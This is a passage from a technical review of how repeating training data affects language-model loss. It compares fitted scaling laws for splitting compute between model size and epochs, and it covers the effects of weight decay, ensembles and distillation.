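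They also trained several models on 100 million unique tokens for different numbers of epochs. The loss of every model rose at around 200 epochs and fell again with more, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Few developers would train for hundreds of epochs, but these runs show that a formula with a single turning point can't hold at every level of repetition. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that the loss can also rise and then fall when developers repeat only a small part of the data.

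### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues measured the cost of repetition as the amount by which Hoffmann's formula, fitted to one-epoch runs, underestimated the loss of repeated ones. This cost grew faster for larger models and smaller data sets. They added a term for it, the overfitting penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U.

P is a constant fitted to the repeated runs. With one epoch, R − 1 is zero and the formula is the same as Hoffmann's. Each repeated token lowers the loss by counting as a full token in the data term, but also raises it by adding to the penalty. The loss starts to rise when the penalty grows faster than the data term shrinks.

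*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) considers cases where a small specialist data set is heavily repeated. It splits held-out loss into training loss and the gap between training and held-out loss, and fits a power law to each. Training loss falls while the gap grows, so held-out loss can fall and then rise.

Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. The runs that repeated data used models with 25 million to 500 million parameters and at most 800 million unique tokens. With only P left to fit, the formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among these runs (R² = 0.95), compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

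Take a model with 250 million parameters, trained for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens. The fitted P was 0.023, so the penalty is

0.023 × 7 × (250/200) ≈ 0.20.

The full fit suggests that this is too high for eight epochs. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a version of the penalty with four constants:

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ,

where δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345, γ = 0.636 and P = 3.27 × 10⁻⁷. P is tiny here only because N and U now enter with different powers. This version explained 99% of the variation among the repeated runs, and gives a penalty of 0.135 for the same example. Because δ is greater than 1, the harm grows faster than the number of repeats, and doubling the repeats makes the penalty 3.2 times as large.

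Their constants give these predictions for the example model:

| Epochs | Loss from limited data | Penalty | Total loss | Total loss, effective-data formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The two formulas nearly agree up to four epochs. At 16 epochs, the effective-data formula predicts the lowest loss in the table, while the penalty formula predicts a loss 0.20 higher than at eight epochs. Even so, 16 epochs are much better than one or two, because the later epochs undo only part of the earlier gain.

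### Where the loss turns

The one-parameter formula gives the best number of epochs for a model of fixed size. At the lowest loss, the benefit of slightly more training equals the added penalty:

βB/(U^β × R^(β+1)) = P × N/U.

Solving for R gives

R_best = [βB × U^(1−β)/(P × N)]^(1/(1+β)).

For the example, this is about 8.4 epochs, which is the best number when compute is unlimited. A developer with a fixed budget might do better with a model of a different size.

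The result depends strongly on P, which varies widely between studies. Lovelace and colleagues refitted their formula to 158 of Muennighoff's runs, which lasted up to 64 epochs. The one-parameter penalty again fit better than the effective-data formula, explaining 94% of the variation among repeated runs compared with at most 87%. But P was only 0.0029, an eighth of its value in their own runs. The exponent on repeats was 1.04, so the harm grew almost in proportion to the number of repeats. The penalty therefore seems to describe both sets of runs well, but the evidence that each repeat does more harm than the last comes mainly from Lovelace's runs.

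An eightfold difference in P has a large effect on the best number of epochs, so a developer can't safely take the turning point from someone else's experiment. For a model with 146 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the turning point is about 9 epochs with the constants from Lovelace's runs and about 75 with those refitted to Muennighoff's runs. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of this size, the best run had 59 epochs.

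Text quality doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiment on a heavily filtered set of educational web pages, P changed by only 5%. The two teams' models, tokenisers and training settings also differed, and any of these could affect P.

### One variable for the cost of repetition

Chai and Xiong found nearly the same penalty by directly measuring the excess loss relative to runs on new text. They fit this excess as 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is (R − 1) × N/U, the quantity that P multiplies in Lovelace's one-parameter formula. The fit explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the excess loss across the 113 runs where the excess was large enough to measure reliably.

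At about four bytes per token, 0.0203 bits per byte is 0.056 in the units of Lovelace's loss. At a z of 1, repetition therefore raised the loss more than twice as much in Chai and Xiong's runs as in Lovelace's. One likely reason is that Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

The studies disagree about whether z alone is enough to predict the penalty from repetition. In Lovelace's four-parameter version, doubling both the model and the unique text leaves z unchanged but raises the penalty by about 40%. In their main set of runs, Chai and Xiong found that model size had almost no further effect once they counted embedding parameters in N. In another of their experiments, larger models had a smaller excess loss at the same z. So z captures most of the effect of model size, but the rest seems to depend on the training set-up.

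### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Some researchers report that repetition harms larger models more, while others find that model size makes little difference. Much of this disagreement arises because the result depends on whether the larger model also gets more unique text.

If the amount of unique text is fixed, z grows in proportion to model size. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. These are the results for the five largest:

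| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Loss after 32 epochs, relative to one epoch (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | +0.496 |

The three smaller models, with 14 million to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even at 64 epochs. Among the five models in the table, doubling the number of parameters reduced the best number of epochs by about 30%. The formula for R_best, with Lovelace's constants, gives a slightly larger reduction of 38%.

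If the unique text grows with the model, z hardly changes. Chai and Xiong also trained seven models, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. On code from GitHub, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew. Training past the best number of epochs also did much more harm on code. After 12 epochs, the web models were still slightly better than after one, but the code models were worse by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte.

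The best number of epochs on web text may not stay stable for much larger models. Embeddings make up over half of the smallest model but only about 7% of the largest, so the total number of parameters grew more slowly than the unique text. This lowered z for the larger models and helped keep their best number of epochs from falling. In models large enough for embeddings to be negligible, this effect disappears, and combining the penalty with Chai and Xiong's one-epoch fit implies that the best number of epochs falls by about 10% each time the model and its text double. Their largest web models showed no such fall, but those models covered less than a tenfold range of sizes.

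### Parameters matter more than compute

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) had already reported in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* that larger models overfit more on repeated text. They trained T5 models, which learn to fill in missing stretches of text, on about 34 billion tokens in total. They used either 34 billion unique tokens once, 537 million 64 times, or 134 million 256 times.

T5-XL, which has 2.8 billion parameters, did worse with 134 million unique tokens than the smaller T5-Large did with 537 million unique tokens. The two runs differ in both model size and the amount of unique text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But both differences raise z for T5-XL, so its worse result is what we would expect from z.

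Their other experiments separate the effect of parameters from that of compute. They halved the number of parameters in one model by using each layer twice, and doubled it in another by using a mixture of experts, while keeping the compute per token about the same. Repetition did less harm to the model with fewer parameters and much more harm to the one with more. When they kept the number of parameters about the same and used two or four times as much compute per token, the harm didn't clearly increase. A mixture-of-experts model with 701 million parameters also overfitted in almost the same way as an ordinary model with 784 million, although it used only 39% as much compute.

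This suggests that N in the penalty should be the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, even though N in 6ND counts only the active ones. A developer who adds experts without adding text would then increase the penalty while barely changing the compute. The evidence comes from one family of models at 256 epochs, far more than most developers would use.

Xue and colleagues also varied the amount of unique text while keeping the number of epochs at 256. Performance got worse with 134 million unique tokens but not with 537 million, where z is only a quarter as large. Replacing the 134 million web tokens with better text, from Wikipedia, didn't prevent the decline. Scores on a reading-comprehension test fell by 2.3 points with Wikipedia and 1.9 with the web text.

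These runs are consistent with using z to judge which models repetition will harm more, but the formula can't predict the amount of harm when z is very large. For T5-XL at 256 epochs, z is over 5,000, about fifty times the largest value in Chai and Xiong's main experiment. Their formula would give an excess loss of nearly 200 bits per byte, far more than the eight bits in a byte.

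## With unique data fixed, should extra compute go to a larger model or to more epochs?

Once a developer is using all the available text, extra compute can go only to more parameters or more epochs. Three teams have fitted laws for dividing it, and they disagree. Muennighoff and colleagues favour more epochs, Lovelace and colleagues favour a larger model, and Chai and Xiong favour increasing both together and then stopping. The evidence mostly supports increasing both at first, then putting more of the compute into the model as the shortage of text becomes severe. The number of useful epochs before that point varies greatly between training set-ups.

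The three teams also studied different degrees of shortage. Dividing the budget, C = 6 × N × R × U, by 6U² gives a simple measure of it:

C/(6U²) = R × N/U.

For a given compute budget and a given text, this number is the same however the compute is split between model size and epochs. It is 0.05 for a one-epoch run with 20 tokens per parameter, and it ranged from about 1.5 to 13 in the main comparisons below.

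### The case for more epochs

Muennighoff and colleagues argued that extra parameters lose value even faster than repeated tokens. Hoffmann's formula predicts that growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on a billion tokens or a single token. But they pointed out that the larger model can't learn anything from a single token that the smaller one couldn't.

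They therefore discounted excess parameters in the same way as repeated tokens. Let N₀ be the best model size for one epoch, which is U/19.5 with their constants. The effective number of parameters is

N_eff = N₀ × [1 + s × (1 − e^(−(N/N₀ − 1)/s))].

The fitted value of s was 5.3, and the matching constant for repeated tokens was 15.4. When a model with four times N₀ parameters is trained for four epochs, one more parameter is worth 57% of an ordinary one, and one more token is worth 82% of a new one. Adding 1% more parameters takes the same compute as adding 1% more tokens, so the extra compute is better used on more epochs.

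The discounts are small at first, so model size and the number of epochs grow at almost the same rate. At four times the compute at which the text runs out, the formula gives a model 1.8 times N₀ and 2.2 epochs. At 156 times that compute, it gives a model 8.7 times N₀ and 18 epochs. Hoffmann's rule, which treats repeated text as new, would give a model 12.5 times N₀ and 12.5 epochs.

The team's grids of training runs support the same conclusion. They trained 93 models on 100 million unique tokens, 34 on 400 million and 37 on 1.5 billion, varying both model size and the number of epochs. With 100 million tokens, the lowest loss was 3.72, from a model with about 20 times as many parameters as the one-epoch optimum, trained for about 60 epochs. The one-epoch optimum had a loss of 8.10.

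They then tested the advice on a larger scale, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations:

| Choice | Parameters | Epochs | Tokens per parameter | Held-out loss | Average score on 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's rule | 8.7 billion | 7.1 | 21 | 2.376 | 23.5% |
| Muennighoff's formula | 6.3 billion | 9.7 | 38 | 2.359 | 25.9% |

The second model had a lower loss and was 27% smaller, so it also takes less compute to run. Its lead in task scores is less convincing, because removing one test with only 56 questions shrinks that lead from 2.4 points to 0.9.

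The measured difference in loss between these two models was 0.017, much larger than the roughly 0.002 that Muennighoff's formula predicts. The formula correctly predicts which model is better, but its discounts account for little of the gain.

### The verdict on Galactica

Muennighoff and colleagues also applied their formula to Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens. For the same compute, the formula gives a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, or 12.75 epochs.

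They suspected that Galactica's developers had chosen a large model expecting repeated tokens to be worth less, but they argued that parameters trained on repeated text are worth even less. They didn't expect exactly 40 billion parameters to be the best size, because they had fitted the formula to web text.

Most of the proposed reduction in model size doesn't depend on the discount for excess parameters. If every repeat is counted as new text, the ratio of 19.5 tokens per parameter gives about 53 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs. Galactica was too large for its compute budget by either calculation, although by Muennighoff's formula the excess size raised its loss by only about 0.02.

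### The case for a larger model

Lovelace and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their overfitting penalty, which is P × (R − 1) × N/U in its simplest form. It might seem to count equally against parameters and epochs, but with a fixed budget it favours the larger model. Since R × N/U is fixed,

(R − 1) × N/U = C/(6U²) − N/U.

A larger N makes the right side smaller. The larger model has to train for fewer epochs, and the reduction in repeats outweighs the growth in parameters. Adding the penalty to Hoffmann's formula changes the condition for the best split to

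αA/N^α + P × N/U = βB/D^β.

The new term on the left is how much the penalty falls when slightly more compute goes into the model. The best model is therefore always larger than the one Hoffmann's formula gives with the same constants. The full four-constant penalty moves the split further because the harm grows faster than the number of repeats.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each of three laws recommended. They fitted all three laws to their own runs and reported the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Each entry below gives parameters, epochs and perplexity:

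| Unique tokens | Compute | Hoffmann's formula | Effective-data formula | Penalty formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million, 12: 25.31 | 500 million, 7: 23.91 | 700 million, 5: 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390 million, 8: 18.95 | 550 million, 6: 18.65 | 700 million, 5: 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 10: 20.44 | 950 million, 7: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3: 17.73 |

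The largest model had the lowest perplexity in every row. In the last row, perplexity fell from 20.44 to 17.73, a drop of 0.14 in loss, which is about eight times the difference in Muennighoff's test. Its advantage was much smaller in the second row, where R × N/U was 6.7, than in the other two, where R × N/U was 13.3.

In this experiment, even Muennighoff's effective-data formula led to larger models and fewer epochs than Hoffmann's. When Lovelace's team fitted Muennighoff's formula to their runs, s was about 500,000, so excess parameters kept practically all their value. Repeated tokens still lost value, so extra compute was better used on a larger model than on more epochs.

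The penalty formula also gives fewer epochs as compute grows. With 250 million unique tokens, the recommended number of epochs fell from six at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to two at 10¹⁹, while the model grew from 350 million to 3 billion parameters.

But this eventually stopped working at the standard weight decay of 0.1. Doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations raised the perplexity from 22.91 to 23.13. With 500 million unique tokens, going from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10¹⁹ raised it from 17.73 to 18.16. Random variation is unlikely to explain these rises, since repeating two of the runs changed their perplexity by only 0.01 and 0.04. In these cases, extra compute made the model worse even when the developer followed the best-fitting law.

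For 250 million unique tokens, the four-constant law predicts that loss reaches a low point at about 420 million parameters and six epochs, which takes 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. It also allows loss to fall again for vastly larger models trained for about one epoch. That second prediction assumes that Hoffmann's size term keeps shrinking as models grow, however little text there is. But in Muennighoff's one-epoch runs on 100 million tokens, the largest models did worse than smaller ones.

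Lovelace's team used the same learning rate for every model, from 15 million to 5 billion parameters. The best learning rate usually changes with model size, so better tuning could move these turning points.

### Why the 2023 advice may rest on a borrowed baseline

Lovelace and colleagues also examined Muennighoff's analysis for the source of the disagreement. Estimating how much less effective repeated data or excess parameters are requires a baseline for ordinary one-epoch runs. Muennighoff's team took this baseline from Hoffmann's C4 runs and fitted only the two discounts to their own runs. Both teams used C4, but with different tokenisers, text preparation and training code.

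The borrowed constants fit Muennighoff's own models poorly, with an R² of 0.71 for loss across the 29 one-epoch runs. Lovelace's team refitted the constants to those runs and got an R² of 0.99. A refit that kept α and β equal did just as well, so the improvement didn't depend on letting them differ.

The discount for excess parameters had compensated for much of this error. With the new baseline, s rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which effectively removes the discount. The fit to all 182 runs improved from an R² of 0.79 to 0.93. The advice also reversed: for 25 billion unique tokens, the refitted law gives a larger model and fewer epochs than its own one-epoch baseline.

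At first sight, this conflicts with Muennighoff's direct test on 25 billion tokens, which the smaller model won. But the two results answer different questions. The test compared 6.3 billion parameters with 8.7 billion, and the larger figure came from the borrowed baseline. In a separate check, Lovelace's team published constants for a one-epoch law fitted to Muennighoff's runs:

L(N, D) = 1.903 + 432.6/N^0.336 + 5360/D^0.387.

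At the test's compute budget, this gives an optimum of about 5.5 billion parameters and 51 tokens per parameter, even if every token is new. So 8.7 billion parameters were probably too many for Muennighoff's set-up, with or without repeated text.

Adding the one-parameter penalty, with P = 0.0029 fitted to the same runs, raises the best size only to about 5.6 billion parameters. The law then correctly predicts a lower loss for the smaller test model, at 2.340 against 2.345 for the larger one. These predictions are much closer to the measured losses of 2.359 and 2.376 than Muennighoff's published formula, which gives about 2.22 for both.

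The test is therefore good evidence against using another team's ratio of tokens to parameters, but weak evidence that repetition itself favours smaller models. A test of that claim would start from the best split of compute between parameters and tokens for new text in the same set-up, then compare larger and smaller models than that on repeated text.

The grid of 93 models still provides evidence for many epochs after the reanalysis, because that evidence needs no baseline. The penalty formula can also reproduce it, because repetition did much less harm in Muennighoff's runs than in Lovelace's. For 100 million unique tokens, the formula with constants fitted to Muennighoff's runs gives the lowest loss at about 110 million parameters and 90 epochs. With constants fitted to Lovelace's runs, the lowest loss is at about 100 million parameters and 12 epochs.

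The advice to favour epochs still circulates. Muennighoff's team kept it in the February 2025 journal version of their paper, which was published before the reanalysis. The June 2026 survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* also recommends that developers who are short of data prioritise epochs.

### Growing both, then stopping

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong found that the best split of compute was close to Hoffmann's. They fitted a formula to their one-epoch runs, added the penalty they had measured for repetition, and looked for the split with the lowest predicted loss at each compute budget.

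The best run had 16 to 24 total tokens per parameter, slightly below the roughly 25 that the same fit gives for new text. Repetition moved the optimum slightly towards a larger model, the same direction as in Lovelace's law. Because the ratio stays nearly fixed, model size and epochs both grow roughly as the square root of compute, as they do under Hoffmann's rule. The fitted exponents were 0.52 to 0.53 for model size and 0.47 to 0.48 for epochs, because the best ratio fell slightly as compute grew.

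The growth ended at these points, where the predicted loss was lowest:

| Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 164 million | 5.3 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 billion | 297 million | 5.6 | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.5 billion | 361 million | 6.1 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Past these points, any further compute raised the predicted loss, no matter how it was split between model size and epochs within the range studied. A larger model and more epochs both increase the harm from repeating data, which had begun to grow faster than the benefit.

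Before the stopping point, the exact split of compute between model size and epochs hardly matters. Treating repeated text as new leads to a model up to a fifth smaller, trained for more epochs, but this raises the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte, which is barely detectable. In a mild shortage, a developer can therefore use the ordinary rule, provided the ratio suits the set-up.

The stopping points are less certain. The optimum in the last row is the largest model in the grid, so the true optimum may be larger. The grid also left out runs with fewer than 5 tokens per parameter. With about 0.5 billion unique tokens, the lowest measured loss came from the 361-million-parameter model after four epochs, not from a model near 164 million parameters.

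### What happens with larger models on the same text

Chai and Xiong's runs with models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens test the stopping rule directly. Each model has about twice as many parameters as the one before, and the number of epochs also rises by doubling. This makes it possible to compare different splits of nearly the same budget. The entries give held-out loss in bits per byte, with epochs in brackets:

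| Parameters | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 1.018 (8) | 1.015 (16) | 1.019 (32) | – |
| 252 million | 1.007 (4) | 0.999 (8) | 1.008 (16) | 1.028 (32) |
| 511 million | 1.028 (2) | 0.994 (4) | 0.993 (8) | 1.025 (16) |
| 1 billion | 1.070 (1) | 1.006 (2) | 0.979 (4) | 1.001 (8) |
| 2 billion | – | 1.054 (1) | 0.989 (2) | 0.964 (4) |

At every budget, the best run lasted four epochs, so each doubling of compute went entirely into a larger model. The loss kept falling well past the predicted stopping point of 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. With the model held at 252 million parameters, adding epochs stopped helping after eight.

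Chai and Xiong estimated from these runs that the best model size grew as C^0.70 across six budgets, and as C^1.0 across the three where the best run had four epochs. They acknowledge that gains beyond their stopping points would require models larger than those in the grid, trained on fewer than 5 tokens per parameter. The best run in the last column had only about 2 tokens per parameter.

These are single runs, and the optimum could lie anywhere between two and eight epochs. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, so an even larger one might have done better at the highest budget. Even so, the results are direct evidence that a larger model can still help after extra epochs have stopped helping.

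### Why the three answers differ

The main comparisons cover quite different conditions:

| | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues | Chai and Xiong, main grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 25 billion | 250 to 500 million | 0.5 to 1.5 billion |
| Size of preferred models | 6.3 billion | 0.7 to 2.2 billion | Up to 361 million |
| Shortage, R × N/U | 2.5 | 6.7 to 13.3 | Up to about 1.7 |
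| Total tokens per parameter in preferred runs | 38 | 0.7 to 3.6 | 16 to 24 |
| Best ratio if every token were new | About 51, after the refit | 7 to 11 | About 25 |
| Regularisation | Commonly used settings | Weight decay of 0.1 | No weight decay or dropout |

The largest difference is in the best ratio for new text, which varies from about 7 to 51 tokens per parameter. In a mild shortage, choosing the right ratio matters far more than any correction for repetition. A developer who uses a ratio from the wrong set-up could make the model too large or too small by a factor of two or more, while Chai and Xiong's correction changes the size by at most about a fifth.

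The degree of data shortage explains much of the rest. Chai and Xiong's formula covers mild shortages, where increasing model size and epochs together works well. Lovelace's tests cover severe shortages, where the preferred models had more parameters than there were unique tokens. There, a smaller model has to repeat the text so often that overfitting cancels much of the benefit. Chai and Xiong's larger models show the transition between the two cases. At R × N/U of about 2, their 511-million-parameter model beat the 252-million one by only 0.005 bits per byte, but at about 8, the 2-billion model beat the 511-million one by 0.061.

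Muennighoff's test used the most text and the largest models, but it doesn't settle the question because its data shortage was fairly mild and it compared only two model sizes. No team has trained models of 10 billion parameters or more under a severe data shortage to compare several ways of splitting a large compute budget between model size and epochs.

Regularisation changes how many epochs a model can use before overfitting cancels the gains. Chai and Xiong used none, so their runs may have reached that point early. Lovelace's team found that stronger weight decay lets both model size and epochs grow further, so the team's turning points apply only to the standard weight decay setting.

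The answer also depends on the scaling formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses separate terms for the loss caused by too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. As training gets longer, the term for too little training shrinks to zero, and the trade-off between the other two sets a finite best model size. Once the model reaches that size, extra compute can go only into longer training. This supports Muennighoff's general advice at very high compute, but it conflicts with the runs above in which more epochs raised the loss.

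### One allocation under all three laws

Suppose a developer has 1 billion unique tokens and 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Since C = 6NRU, the number of parameters times the number of epochs has to equal

N × R = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ / (6 × 10⁹) = 2 billion.

A model of 250 million parameters can train for eight epochs, and one of 500 million for four. At 19.5 tokens per parameter, Hoffmann's rule gives a model of 320 million parameters trained for 6.2 epochs.

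Under Muennighoff's published formula, N₀ is 51 million and the best split of compute is about 250 million parameters and eight epochs. The formula would count a model of 550 million parameters as only 280 million, because it discounts most of the parameters above N₀.

Lovelace's law, with four penalty constants and standard weight decay, gives about 550 million parameters and 3.6 epochs. These are its predictions for that split and for Muennighoff's:

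| Parameters | Epochs | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 8 | 0.656 | 0.291 | 0.034 | 0.981 |
| 550 million | 3.6 | 0.518 | 0.407 | 0.019 | 0.944 |

Most of the difference comes from the ordinary size and data terms, not the penalty. Without the penalty, Lovelace's constants would still give about 470 million parameters. The two laws imply different ratios for new text, and their corrections for repetition go in opposite directions.

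Chai and Xiong's law gives 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, and would leave about a sixth of the budget unspent.

Their runs on 1 billion unique tokens provide a rough check, both at this budget and at four times as much compute:

| Law | Split at 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Loss of nearest run | Split at 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | Loss of nearest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 250 million, 8 epochs | 0.999 | 450 million, 18 epochs | 1.025 |
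| Lovelace and colleagues | 550 million, 3.6 epochs | 0.994 | 3.3 billion, 2.4 epochs | 0.964 |
| Chai and Xiong | 297 million, 5.6 epochs | – | Unchanged | – |

At the larger budget, the run closest to Lovelace's choice is the 2-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs, which is only a loose match. The check also puts Muennighoff's choice at a disadvantage, because these models were trained without weight decay and repetition harmed them more than it harmed Muennighoff's models.

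At the smaller budget, the two measured choices differ by only 0.005 bits per byte, so any of the three laws would work fairly well. At the larger budget, they differ by 0.061. Following Muennighoff's formula in this set-up would have used four times as much compute and led to a higher loss. Stopping at the point given by Chai and Xiong's law would have left four-fifths of the budget unused and missed most of the improvement still available from a larger model.

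## How far do weight decay, ensembles and other training methods change the answer?

Each law for dividing compute between parameters and epochs describes models trained in one way. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and Lovelace and colleagues fitted their main law to models trained with the standard weight decay of 0.1. With methods that limit memorisation better, larger models keep improving on the same text, and extra compute keeps helping up to much larger budgets.

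### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, does this by multiplying each parameter by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight-decay setting. A parameter therefore stays large only if updates from the training text keep offsetting the shrinkage. A pattern that occurs throughout the text produces such updates at almost every step, while a single memorised passage produces them only once per epoch.

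Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go with 200 million unique tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They first kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each model size. The lowest loss was about 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Then they tuned weight decay as well, until changing any single setting no longer helped:

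| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

For the two largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the standard one. Loss now fell with every increase in size, following

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. Doubling the model halves the excess over 3.43. The limit of 3.43 is an extrapolation from only four model sizes, though it changed by at most 0.02 across three random seeds.

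The largest model had 140 times as many parameters as Hoffmann's rule gives for 200 million tokens. Its run took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the 6ND count, roughly a thousand times the compute at which that much text runs out under that rule. The shortage, R × N/U, was 56, compared with at most 13.3 in the runs that Lovelace and colleagues used to compare the three scaling laws. A larger model still helped at this level of shortage. The best number of epochs halved as the model grew about ninefold, so almost all the extra compute went into parameters.

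Strong weight decay raises the loss when text is plentiful. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments at a weight decay of 1.0, the coefficient P in their overfitting penalty fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007, but the one-epoch loss rose at every compute budget. For a model with 250 million parameters trained once on 5 billion tokens, their fitted constants give a loss of 2.85 at the standard weight decay and 2.99 at 1.0.

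With little text, the lower penalty can outweigh this cost. These are the predictions for the same model on 200 million unique tokens:

| Epochs | Loss, weight decay 0.1 | Loss, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 12 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 3.41 | 3.18 |

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that their law favoured at each setting. Each entry gives parameters, epochs and perplexity:

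| Unique tokens | Compute | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350 million, 6: 23.38 | 350 million, 6: 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million, 5: 22.91 | 550 million, 6: 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 billion, 2: 23.13 | 1 billion, 6: 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 5: 18.52 | 830 million, 4: 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 billion, 2: 18.16 | 2.5 billion, 4: 16.63 |

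With strong weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations lowered perplexity from 21.66 to 20.34 instead of raising it. At the largest budgets, the best model is smaller and trains for more epochs with strong weight decay than with standard weight decay. But as compute grows under strong weight decay, the best number of epochs stays the same and the extra compute goes into a larger model, much as in Kim's experiments.

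The best weight decay depends on the compute budget and the amount of unique data. With 100 million unique tokens, Lovelace's law predicts a lower loss at a weight decay of 1.0 than at 0.5 from about 10¹⁸ operations, but with 400 million it does so only from 1.4 × 10¹⁹. At a weight decay of 3.0, P is a 29th of its standard value, but E, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, rises from 1.84 to 2.79. Developers also can't copy another team's setting without considering the learning rate, which changes its effect. Kim's learning rates were 5 to 15 times Lovelace's, so under the AdamW rule the same weight decay would shrink the weights 5 to 15 times as much at each step.

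### Averaging several models

A developer with spare compute can also train several models on the same text and combine them into an ensemble, which averages their scores for each possible next token. Kim and colleagues built ensembles from models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text.

As more 300-million-parameter models were added to an ensemble, its loss approached 3.34, below the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. Three models were enough to get below that limit. By the 6ND count, training them took about 30% more compute than training the single 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose loss on the fitted curve is about 3.47.

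Kim and colleagues cite a theory that text often contains several features that each support a correct prediction. A single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models may learn different ones. This would help explain why the best members of a large ensemble are more overfitted than the best single model. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. The best number of epochs therefore depends on whether the developer will use the model alone or average it with others.

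Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as saved data. They trained the standard recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion unique tokens, fitted a curve to its lowest losses, and read off how much text it would need to match each improved method:

| Method, on 200 million unique tokens | Unique tokens the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, tuned weight decay | 2.09 times as many |
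| One model, estimated limit of size | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times |
| Ensemble, estimated limit of size and number | 5.17 times |

The first and third rows come from trained models. The other two are extrapolations, and the last row relies on curves fitted to the limits of other curves. The fits suggest that the savings would be about the same with more text, but the experiments used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens.

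An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, removes most of that compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The best single model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the new model 3.36, so distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

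Even a single 300-million-parameter model was a useful teacher. A new model of the same size, trained on the original text and text generated by the teacher, reached a loss of about 3.43. The generated text added no outside information, since the teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the new model in effect averages what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from scratch.

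Some of these methods also helped when Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model, was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained with an earlier recipe on the full 73 billion tokens. But stronger weight decay didn't help, so the settings for training from scratch may not work for a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

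### Varying the text between epochs

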